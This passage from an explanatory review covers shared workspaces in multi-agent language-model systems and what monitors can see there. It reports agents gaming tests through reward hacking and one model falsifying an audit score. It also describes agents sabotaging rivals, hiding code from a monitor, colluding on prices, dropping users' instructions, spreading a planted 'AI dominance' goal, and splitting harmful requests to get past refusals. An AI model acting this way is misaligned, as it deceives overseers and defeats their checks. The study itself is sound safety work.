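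The experiment mostly tested where and when the brain broadcasts. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the computational core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that supporters could keep the core while changing their account of the biology. Artificial networks offer better evidence about whether competition and broadcast are useful, because researchers can add or remove each mechanism.

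### A network with a few shared slots

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built a global workspace into several kinds of neural network. Their specialists are parts of a single network, so they are much smaller than the components of an agent system. The specialists communicate through the workspace, whereas normally each would exchange information with every other. The workspace has a handful of slots, each holding a vector (a list of numbers).

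At each stage, the specialists first write to the slots. Let $M$ be a matrix with one row per slot and $R$ a matrix with one row per specialist. In slightly simplified notation, the new contents are

$$M \leftarrow \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{(M W^q)(R W^e)^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) R W^v$$

The network learns the $W$ matrices in training. $MW^q$ gives each slot a query based on its current contents, and $RW^e$ gives each specialist a key based on its current state. Multiplying the queries by the keys produces a score for each pair of slot and specialist. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax function turns each slot's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the slot receives the specialists' contributions, $RW^v$, mixed in those proportions. A further step blends the result with the slot's old contents, so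 information can persist from one stage to the next.

With this "soft" competition, every specialist has some influence. If three specialists score 2, 1 and 0 for a slot, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the "hard" version, only the $k$ highest-scoring specialists may write. With $k = 2$, the weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The third specialist then has no effect on the slot at that stage, but it still receives the broadcast.

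For the broadcast, each specialist reads the slots and updates its own state. For a specialist $k$ with state $h_k$, and a slot $j$ with contents $m_j$,

$$s_{k,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(h_k \hat{W}^q)(m_j \hat{W}^e)^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_k \leftarrow h_k + \sum_j s_{k,j}\, m_j \hat{W}^v$$

This time the specialist supplies the query and the slots supply the keys. The weight $s_{k,j}$ determines how much specialist $k$ takes from slot $j$. Every specialist can read every slot, but two specialists may take very different information from the same broadcast.

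The workspace also saves computation. Direct exchange among 100 specialists takes 10,000 scores per stage, while a workspace with eight slots takes 800 for writing and 800 for reading.

The clearest evidence that a small workspace helps came from a task in which a network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots and measured how well the network kept the balls apart in its internal representation, where 1 is perfect:

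| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the drop in performance at ten slots as support for limiting capacity. But two slots did worse than no workspace, so narrowing the workspace to make it easier to monitor could reduce performance.

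Other results were weaker. When tracking a hidden object in video, the soft version scored 71.3% and the hard version 71.1%, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. These differences are about as large as the variation Goyal and colleagues report for each model. Networks with a workspace were better at carrying over what they had learned from one Atari game to another, with a median improvement of 11 to 13%. The networks were tiny by current standards, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

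### Workspaces in language models

Several recent language-model systems use global workspace theory. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) mentions the Unified Mind Model, a general design for agents, and CogniPair, which simulates speed dating and hiring. The paper itself borrows only the pattern of competition and broadcast, to detect when an agent's tools fail and decide which warning to deal with first. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* mentions a workspace that researchers built into language models after their initial training.

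However, a system can have a workspace without using it much. He and Wu (2026) developed a way to check this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* They built a small language model whose internal modules can exchange information only through a workspace. One module reads records of who is holding each object, and another reads records of where each person is. The model needs both sets of records to answer "Where is the football?"

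In their example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the message, the answer will be "room". If the message contains a finished answer and the second module passes it on, the answer will be "kitchen". If the second module uses the message to look up Bill in its own records, the answer will be "hospital". Across 2,048 such cases, the model gave the "hospital" type of answer 97% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the researchers left the message unchanged.

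Other models failed the check. In one design, a single module could read all the records. Two models with this design answered every test question correctly, but when He and Wu blanked out everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still right. Two more models had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. In one, the receiving module passed on finished answers, and in the other it combined the message with its own records. An overseer therefore can't tell from a system's design alone whether its components use what they receive.

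In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something like a workspace that nobody designed. For each word in the model's vocabulary, their method finds a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word later. Together, these patterns make up what they call the J-space. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space accounts for under 10% of the model's internal activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once.

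Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that many processes use the same information. But much of the model's processing bypasses the J-space. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish.

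The resemblance to Baars's theory is partial. Gurnee and colleagues note that the model has no obviously separate specialists and that the broadcast happens in a single pass through the network, without the brain's feedback loops. In the collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but are not yet convinced that these form a single workspace. The J-space is also inside one model, so reading it helps examine that model's reasoning but doesn't show what a group of agents has written in a shared file.

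### Two inferences about monitoring

A narrow workspace would probably have two consequences for oversight. Both are inferences from the design, because none of these studies tested a monitor on agents that share a narrow workspace.

First, a monitor could read everything that reaches all the components in one small place. Suppose the AI Village's 27 agents could communicate only through a workspace, each agent proposed one entry per round, and the scaffold broadcast only the best entry. A monitor could then follow all of their communication by reading one entry per round instead of 27. It could also hold an entry back before any other agent saw it.

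Monitoring the workspace works only if the agents have no other way to communicate. He and Wu gave two of their models a second route between modules and trained them to work with either route. When the workspace was shut off, one model got only 22 fewer answers right out of 512, and the other only 6 fewer, so a monitor at the workspace could have missed most of what the modules needed from each other. The entries also have to be readable. The slots in Goyal and colleagues' networks hold mixtures of numbers, which a person can't read directly. The J-space comes closer to readable text. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during an audit before its release, "manipulation" appeared there as it typed the false values. But Neel Nanda, who reproduced the main findings on another model, expects the method to miss some important things and raise false alarms.

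Second, the monitor would not see the losing candidates or the work inside each component. In the purchasing example, a monitor that read the file could notice two prices for the part, 9 dollars and 90 dollars. If the scaffold broadcasts only the higher-rated price, the monitor never sees the disagreement. The scaffold could log every candidate and its rating, but the monitor would have to read the log too to find such disagreements, and would lose much of the benefit of the narrow workspace.

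The football example in He and Wu shows why the work inside a component matters. The message that crosses the workspace identifies Bill, but the answer, "hospital", comes from the receiving module's own records. A monitor that read only the message couldn't predict the answer. Similarly, a broadcast of "unit price: 9 dollars" doesn't reveal how many units the analyst will recommend.

Both inferences depend only on how information can travel through the system, not on whether global workspace theory explains consciousness. Even if later experiments refute the theory, a monitor at a narrow workspace will still have access only to what passes through it.

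### How agent workspaces differ

The bigger problem is that most agent workspaces are not built like this. Butlin and colleagues list four conditions for a global workspace: specialists that work in parallel, a store with limited capacity, broadcast to every specialist, and current contents that help determine what enters next. Goyal and colleagues' network roughly meets all four, but the agent systems do not:

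| Condition | Goyal and colleagues | Han and Zhang | The purchasing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Parts of one network | Agents with assigned roles | Four components that take turns |
| Limited capacity | Yes, a few slots | No, though a cleaner deletes some messages | No |
| Broadcast | Every specialist can read every slot | Every agent chosen for the round reads the whole store | Each component gets the entries that match its query |
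| Contents affect what enters | Yes, through the slots' queries | Indirectly, through the choice of agents | No, any component can add an entry |

Han and Zhang's system has something close to broadcast but no bottleneck. The purchasing team's file has neither, like a code repository or a folder of shared documents. Such stores are large and keep old entries, and each component reads only part of them. So a monitor can't assume that an entry has reached every component, or even one.

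The bottleneck in these systems is instead at each component's context, which has room for only so much text. The retrieval procedure selects entries separately for each component. With four components, there are four small selections to watch instead of one, and an entry left out of one context may still get into another. A builder could create a common bottleneck by having the scaffold put the same one-page summary into every context. A monitor could easily read that page, but the components could still pass each other anything else through the files.

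## How do language-model agents fail when they share a workspace?

When a group of agents fails, the shared workspace may be the cause, or the models might have failed without it. The difference matters because tighter control of a shared notes file won't prevent a mistake that every agent would make alone. The direct way to find out is to run the same models with the same instructions but no shared workspace, and see whether they still fail. Few studies do exactly that, but several recent ones come close.

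### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven multi-agent systems, several of which imitate a software company with agents in different jobs. Annotators read the records of more than 150 runs from five of the systems. They started without a list of failures and labeled each problem they found until new runs produced no new labels.

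Three annotators then separately labelled the same five runs. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The first score was 0.24, which is equivalent to 62% agreement if chance alone would produce 50%. The annotators rewrote, split and merged the definitions until they reached 0.88, or 94% agreement under the same assumption. A language model that applied the final definitions scored 0.77 for agreement with the human experts.

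The list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of recorded failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 42% | Repeating a finished step, not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 37% | Failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task |
| Task verification | 21% | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

These shares come from the paper's second version, published in April 2025. The first version, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes, covered five systems and 150 tasks. A diagram in the second version still shows shares of 37%, 31% and 31%, which appear to be the older figures. A third version, from October 2025, expanded the collection to 1,642 runs. If adding systems and tasks can change a group's share by ten points, the shares are a poor predictor of how often a new system will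 fail in each way.

The groups also don't separate failures of sharing from failures of individual models. The most common failure under "inter-agent misalignment", at 14% of the total, was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which involve sharing much more directly, together made up about 2%.

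*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists only communication failures, and it allows several labels per run because failures often have several interacting causes. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether the same problems are just as common in runs that succeed.

The systems that Cemri and colleagues measured failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, on different benchmarks and with models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3. The researchers expected that better models alone would not fix this, because even skilled people fail in a badly designed organization. Experiments with newer models give that view some support, although the newest models avoid several of the failures.

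### What 45 agents gained from a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a search for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The 45 agents had the same prompt, worked on separate virtual machines and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were new and valid. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 found by independent agents that were each assigned a part of the code.

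That comparison makes the group look more effective than it was. The group used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. At the same rate of discovery, the independent agents would have found about 87 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens. They also had instructions to search only each project's core directories, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities the group found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the group and the independent agents used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability.

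The group found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. Its members built tools and specialized in particular kinds of vulnerability. But they could also choose where to look, so the experiment can't show how much of their success came from the forum.

Coordination is harder when agents depend on each other's code than when they search for vulnerabilities, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. In one case of such dependence, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. In the largest groups, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, which are proposals to add code to the shared version. Few were merged, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

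Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only those running on Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while working on the same files. Appointing one agent chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad in every version.

The proposals conflicted because the agents shared a repository. The agents that kept to their own files avoided these conflicts but gave up much of the benefit of working together.

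### When every agent has the same idea

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch (a separate line of work in the repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. Agents with separate repositories would probably have chosen names just as similar, but the duplicates would have been harmless.

Agents can make similar choices even when they can communicate. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have shared what they had learned.

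Identical choices do more damage when agents compete for a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. One agent using the same tactic would have put far less load on the system. A shared store might help here. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, though it notes that this depends on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model cooperates.

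Agents can also coordinate when they shouldn't. Anthropic had three to eight agents set their own selling prices, each with the goal of maximizing its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, which were also a shared workspace.

### A fact that only one member knows

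A group should be able to pool what its members know. Anthropic tested this by having groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts known to all four agents favored the worse option, but individual agents also had facts of their own that should have led the group to choose the better one.

Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The models could evidently weigh the evidence, so the difficulty was in passing facts between agents and getting the group to weigh those facts against an apparent consensus.

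A shared file wouldn't necessarily help when only one agent has the decisive fact. That agent would have to write it down, and the others would have to give that one entry more weight than several that disagreed with it.

Giving a lone source more weight is also risky. In a related experiment, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have caught the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

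Telling agents to be more skeptical could therefore help with the liar but hurt with the hidden fact. The old $90 invoice in the purchasing team's file could be either a false entry or a true one that only one agent knew about. Checking where it came from and looking at the supplier's page again would be more useful than a general instruction to trust or doubt.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

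In another of Anthropic's experiments, three instances of the same model had access to a server running a Python program. Each had instructions to move the program to a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

With every model, the agents soon treated each other's work as deliberate interference. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program report that it was written in TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

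Anthropic sorted how the runs ended into force (one agent locks the others out), passivity (all but one give up), truce (all agree to a resolution) and no settlement. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent first locked the others out and later reversed the lockout.

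Agents can also reach a truce without giving users what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions without consulting those users.

The agents sabotaged each other although nobody told them to. This failure required both a shared server and conflicting human instructions. A scaffold that let only one agent at a time change the program could have prevented much of the damage, even with the same models.

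### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from the entries they read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this for reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

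Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Its instructions were to write no special code for particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

Agents in teams could open a file that showed the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the visible tests usually had the label "accepted", and other code had the label "rejected". The following results are all for the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, but come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

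| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by others (agent working alone) | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, where the next agent could copy it. Vaid did not test whether removing it would have stopped the spread.

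The wording of the team instructions produced the first cheats, and the shared record then spread them. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team members who had an empty file and didn't get the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated.

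When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared as a teammate's work. This suggests that much of the effect comes from having a working cheat in the context, whoever wrote it. Vaid offers two explanations: the "accepted" label acts as permission, and the code provides a method that works where every honest solution has failed. The label's large effect supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

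Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one agent in each that cheated every round. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

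The comparison between neighbors is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbors at random. Some of the gap could come from conditions that encouraged both an agent and its neighbors to cheat. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty. The spread of cheating also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem.

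Cheating also varied by model. Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the 94% figure describes that model in this setup and may not apply to agents in general.

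### Why a warning worked in one study and often failed in another

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of spread that was much easier to stop. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that an agent adopts and is then led by it to pass on. Some examples were mostly harmless, such as a love of whales, but others were not, such as a belief that AI should dominate people. The researchers had a language model write and repeatedly revise prompts to make each idea more contagious.

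In one experiment, six coding agents shared files and could message each other. The researchers planted a belief in AI dominance in one agent through its system prompt (its standing instructions). When the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the belief spread to others, which sometimes abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to preserve it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it.

In another setup, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an infected agent passes the idea on in a share $p$ of its meetings and meets $k$ new agents, it infects on average

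$$R = kp$$

others, and the idea keeps spreading if $R$ is above 1. Agents that had saved the idea in a file that the scaffold copied into their system prompt infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, so about two meetings each would be enough. If they had saved it in another file, the rate was 17%, and it would take about six. Many of the latter never mentioned the idea at their next meeting. An entry's effect therefore depended heavily on whether the scaffold put it in front of the model.

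A short paragraph in the system prompt warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the transmission completely in the paired setup. It still worked when the researchers tried to evolve ideas that could get past it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the idea from their files.

In Vaid's experiments, warnings did less to prevent cheating when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted.

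*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates two conditions for contagion: a shared resource has to expose an agent to a behavior, and the agent has to adopt it. The studies differ on both conditions. An agent with a mind virus had to decide to send it on, and agents with tasks to do often forgot to. In Vaid's teams, the scaffold put every submission in the shared record, so a cheat could spread even if the agent that wrote it never mentioned it.

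The cheat in Vaid's experiments was also more tempting to adopt than a mind virus. It solved the problem the agent was stuck on, and the system itself had apparently approved it, whereas adopting a mind virus meant taking on a goal unrelated to the agent's work.

Papadopoulos and colleagues put a warning describing the attack in the system prompt, so the agent read it before encountering the idea. In Vaid's experiments, the warning came from another agent after the cheat was already in the record. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) supports the view that timing matters. It found that preventing a belief from becoming established in a group of agents was easier than dislodging it afterward. Giving an agent a simple prior belief could make it refuse new claims entirely.

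But a standing instruction isn't always enough. Vaid's agents had instructions from the start that explicitly forbade the cheat. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents played games that reward exploiting others, and repeating the system prompt often made the spread of antisocial behavior worse. A warning that describes how bad behavior spreads may work better than repeating the rule, but neither Vaid nor Papadopoulos and colleagues tested such a warning against a cheat that agents had already accepted.

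The studies also used mostly different models, so the warnings may not explain all of the difference. Papadopoulos and colleagues optimized their ideas for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and say other methods might produce more contagious ones.

### Confusion and agreement in a shared chat

Agents that run for days and talk to many people can affect each other in less orderly ways. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. Most of the failures involved a person manipulating a single agent, but in a few cases agents affected each other through shared channels. These are individual episodes without a comparison group, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

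In one episode, an agent named Flux mistook its own earlier messages in a Discord channel for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Another agent, Ash, correctly described the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux corrected it after about six minutes. The confusion arose from how the channel presented Flux's own messages, so clearer labels might have prevented it.

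The researchers also told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used only about 60,000 tokens, but the agents also started their own project, a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a program to check for new messages indefinitely.

In a more serious case, a researcher persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him and link to it from its memory file. The researcher could edit the document, and he later added special days on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. On one of these days, Ash emailed Flux to try to get it to shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked, so the researcher could potentially influence both agents by editing one document.

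Agreement between agents can also be misleading. Doug and Mira, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, received an email from someone claiming to be their owner, who said an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both correctly rejected the email, but they confirmed their judgment by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen. They then praised each other's caution in the chat. Two instances of the same model could easily have made this mistake separately, and reading each other's conclusions made them more confident without giving them any new evidence.

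The same agents also used a shared Discord channel to correct a mistake. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner told them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in the channel, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher's request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher and asked their owner how cautious it should be.

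## When does a behavior belong to the group rather than to any member?

People often call a surprising group failure "emergent", but the word covers three different claims, and each needs different evidence. An overseer who confuses them may try to fix the wrong thing, such as one agent's prompt when the problem is how the agents respond to each other.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The weakest claim is that the behavior was uninstructed, meaning that nobody told any member to do it. An investigator can check this by reading every prompt and later instruction. Anthropic's pricing agents matched each other's prices to the penny without being told to. But almost any mistake is also uninstructed, including one that an agent makes alone, as when the purchasing team's searcher misread a price.

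A stronger claim is that the behavior depends on the group, because no member would do it alone. Testing this requires comparing the group with the same model working alone, over many runs. But "alone" could mean that the model is given the whole job, one member's part of it, or a file that other agents appear to have written. The model may behave well in one of these situations and badly in another.

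The remaining claim is that someone could predict the outcome by studying the members together but not by studying each one separately. Information theorists call this synergy. Detecting it takes records of many runs or rounds and a statistical test.

A behavior can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. A scaffold could instruct two components to produce a synergistic outcome, so a synergistic behavior can still be an instructed one. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone and usually copied a teammate's accepted cheat, so their cheating depended on the group. Yet an observer could predict an agent's behavior fairly well from the contents of its file, without looking at the rest of the team.

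### Two random bits

Suppose two components each write a random bit, 0 or 1, to the workspace, and the scaffold places an order only if the bits differ. This rule is the exclusive-or:

| A's bit | B's bit | Order placed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing, $X$, reduces uncertainty about another, $Y$:

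$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning $X$. The scaffold places an order half the time, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Learning that A wrote 0 leaves both outcomes equally likely, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit and A's bit gives 0 bits of information. B's bit alone also gives 0 bits. Learning both bits removes all the uncertainty, so together they give 1 bit of information, all of it synergy.

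A monitor that read only A's trace would do no better than chance, even after a thousand runs. In the opposite case, redundancy, B copies A's bit and the scaffold places an order whenever the bit is 1. Either trace alone then gives the full 1 bit, and reading the other adds nothing.

Synergy also depends on how the members usually behave, even when the scaffold's rule stays the same. If A writes 1 in 90% of runs, B's bit alone gives 0.53 bits about the order, and the remaining 0.47 require both members' bits. If A always writes 1, B's bit alone determines the order, and the synergy is zero.

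### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a test for synergy in groups of language models. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents there are.

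In Riedl's example, ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to 55. If every agent guesses 5, the total of 50 is too low. If they all move to 6, the total of 60 is too high, and the group can swing back and forth indefinitely. The group would succeed if five agents guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but that requires agents to respond differently to the same feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt gave each agent an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer. The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

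One of the main scores compares the group with its members:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is how far the group's total is from the target in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target. The first term measures how well this round's group error predicts the next one. The sum adds up how well each agent's guess predicts it on its own. If $S$ is positive, the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' guesses do separately.

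$S$ can miss synergy because, when agents behave alike, the sum counts the same information several times. Riedl therefore also calculated, for each pair of agents, how much of the information about their next guesses came only from their two current guesses together.

Either score could be positive by chance, or because all the agents react to the same feedback. To rule this out, Riedl compared the real scores with null models, which show what the scores would be without coordination. One swaps guesses among agents within each round, which destroys individual roles. Another shuffles short blocks of rounds, which disrupts coordination over time. A third subtracts the behavior of simulated agents that always guess the midpoint and never adapt to each other.

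The results are mixed. On $S$, only 3.5% of groups individually reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence for an effect comes from pooling the groups, whose typical score was above the shuffled baseline with every prompt. On the pair measure, 32% of groups individually reached significance, but the theory-of-mind groups did so least often, at 18%.

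In a stricter analysis of the pair measure, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the simulated agents' results. Only the theory-of-mind groups still showed synergy (p = 0.025). When Riedl kept the three levels but used a simpler correction for trends over time, they were the only groups that didn't show synergy (p = 0.99). Riedl attributes that failure to sparse data, but the finding is fairly weak evidence because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

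The theory-of-mind prompt had a clearer effect on stability. Three agents' current guesses helped predict the group's next error with this prompt, but not with the other two prompts. However, the best pair in each trio predicted the error about as well as all three agents. The prompts didn't significantly change how often groups found the target. Synergy alone didn't predict success either, though groups with both synergy and redundancy did better.

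### What a synergy score leaves open

The synergy score doesn't indicate whether coordination is harmful. Agents that divide up a list of bugs could score the same as agents that illegally divide up a market. To tell them apart, someone has to look at what the agents are doing and decide whether it is acceptable.

Some harmful group behavior could lower $S$. If every agent in a network copied the same cheat, their behavior would be highly redundant, and the others could be predicted from one agent's code. An overseer who used synergy as an alarm could miss the spread of cheating.

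Riedl did not try to show that groups outperform single agents, so the experiment can't establish that a behavior depends on the group. It also used only one game, whose exclusive-or-like structure rewards complementary choices. An overseer would have to choose the group outcome $V$ in advance, which is difficult when the worry is about behavior nobody has thought of.

Still, if the coordination is real, it arose without any messages between the agents. They shared only the words "too high" or "too low", so a monitor looking for suspicious messages would have found none.

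### When each member is safe and the group isn't

For safety testing, the most important claim is that a behavior depends on the group. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that many safety properties don't carry over from members to groups. For example, even if every agent refuses harmful requests, someone can split a harmful project among them in parts that look harmless. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 did this with Claude in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Each sub-agent could judge only its own request, and each request looked benign.

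Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a similar result for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. They start from an earlier model with one agent, which can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or veto the action. Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. Acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2 on average if the person always judges correctly, because the person approves the action when it is worth 4 and vetoes it when it is worth −2. Uncertainty therefore gives the agent a reason to wait. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, an agent that is confident enough does better by acting.

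Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good as its other options when every other agent is off. For groups, they use Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no agent could do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no agent in any equilibrium would do worse by waiting.

Their example has two countries, each with an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. These are the payoffs to system A, and system B's are the mirror image:

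| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| A is off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B is off, A prefers to wait, so a test of A alone would find it corrigible. A also prefers to wait if B waits. But if B acts, A gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. It is therefore an equilibrium for both systems to act, even though each would get 6 if both waited.

The two countries have conflicting interests, but the main theorem doesn't depend on conflict. It assumes that everyone receives the same payoff, the agents are unsure what it will be, and the person sometimes errs. Under these assumptions, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group if the values of their actions add up, but may not if the actions interact.

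Suppose an agent's belief about the value of its action follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the person is. The agent waits as long as

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

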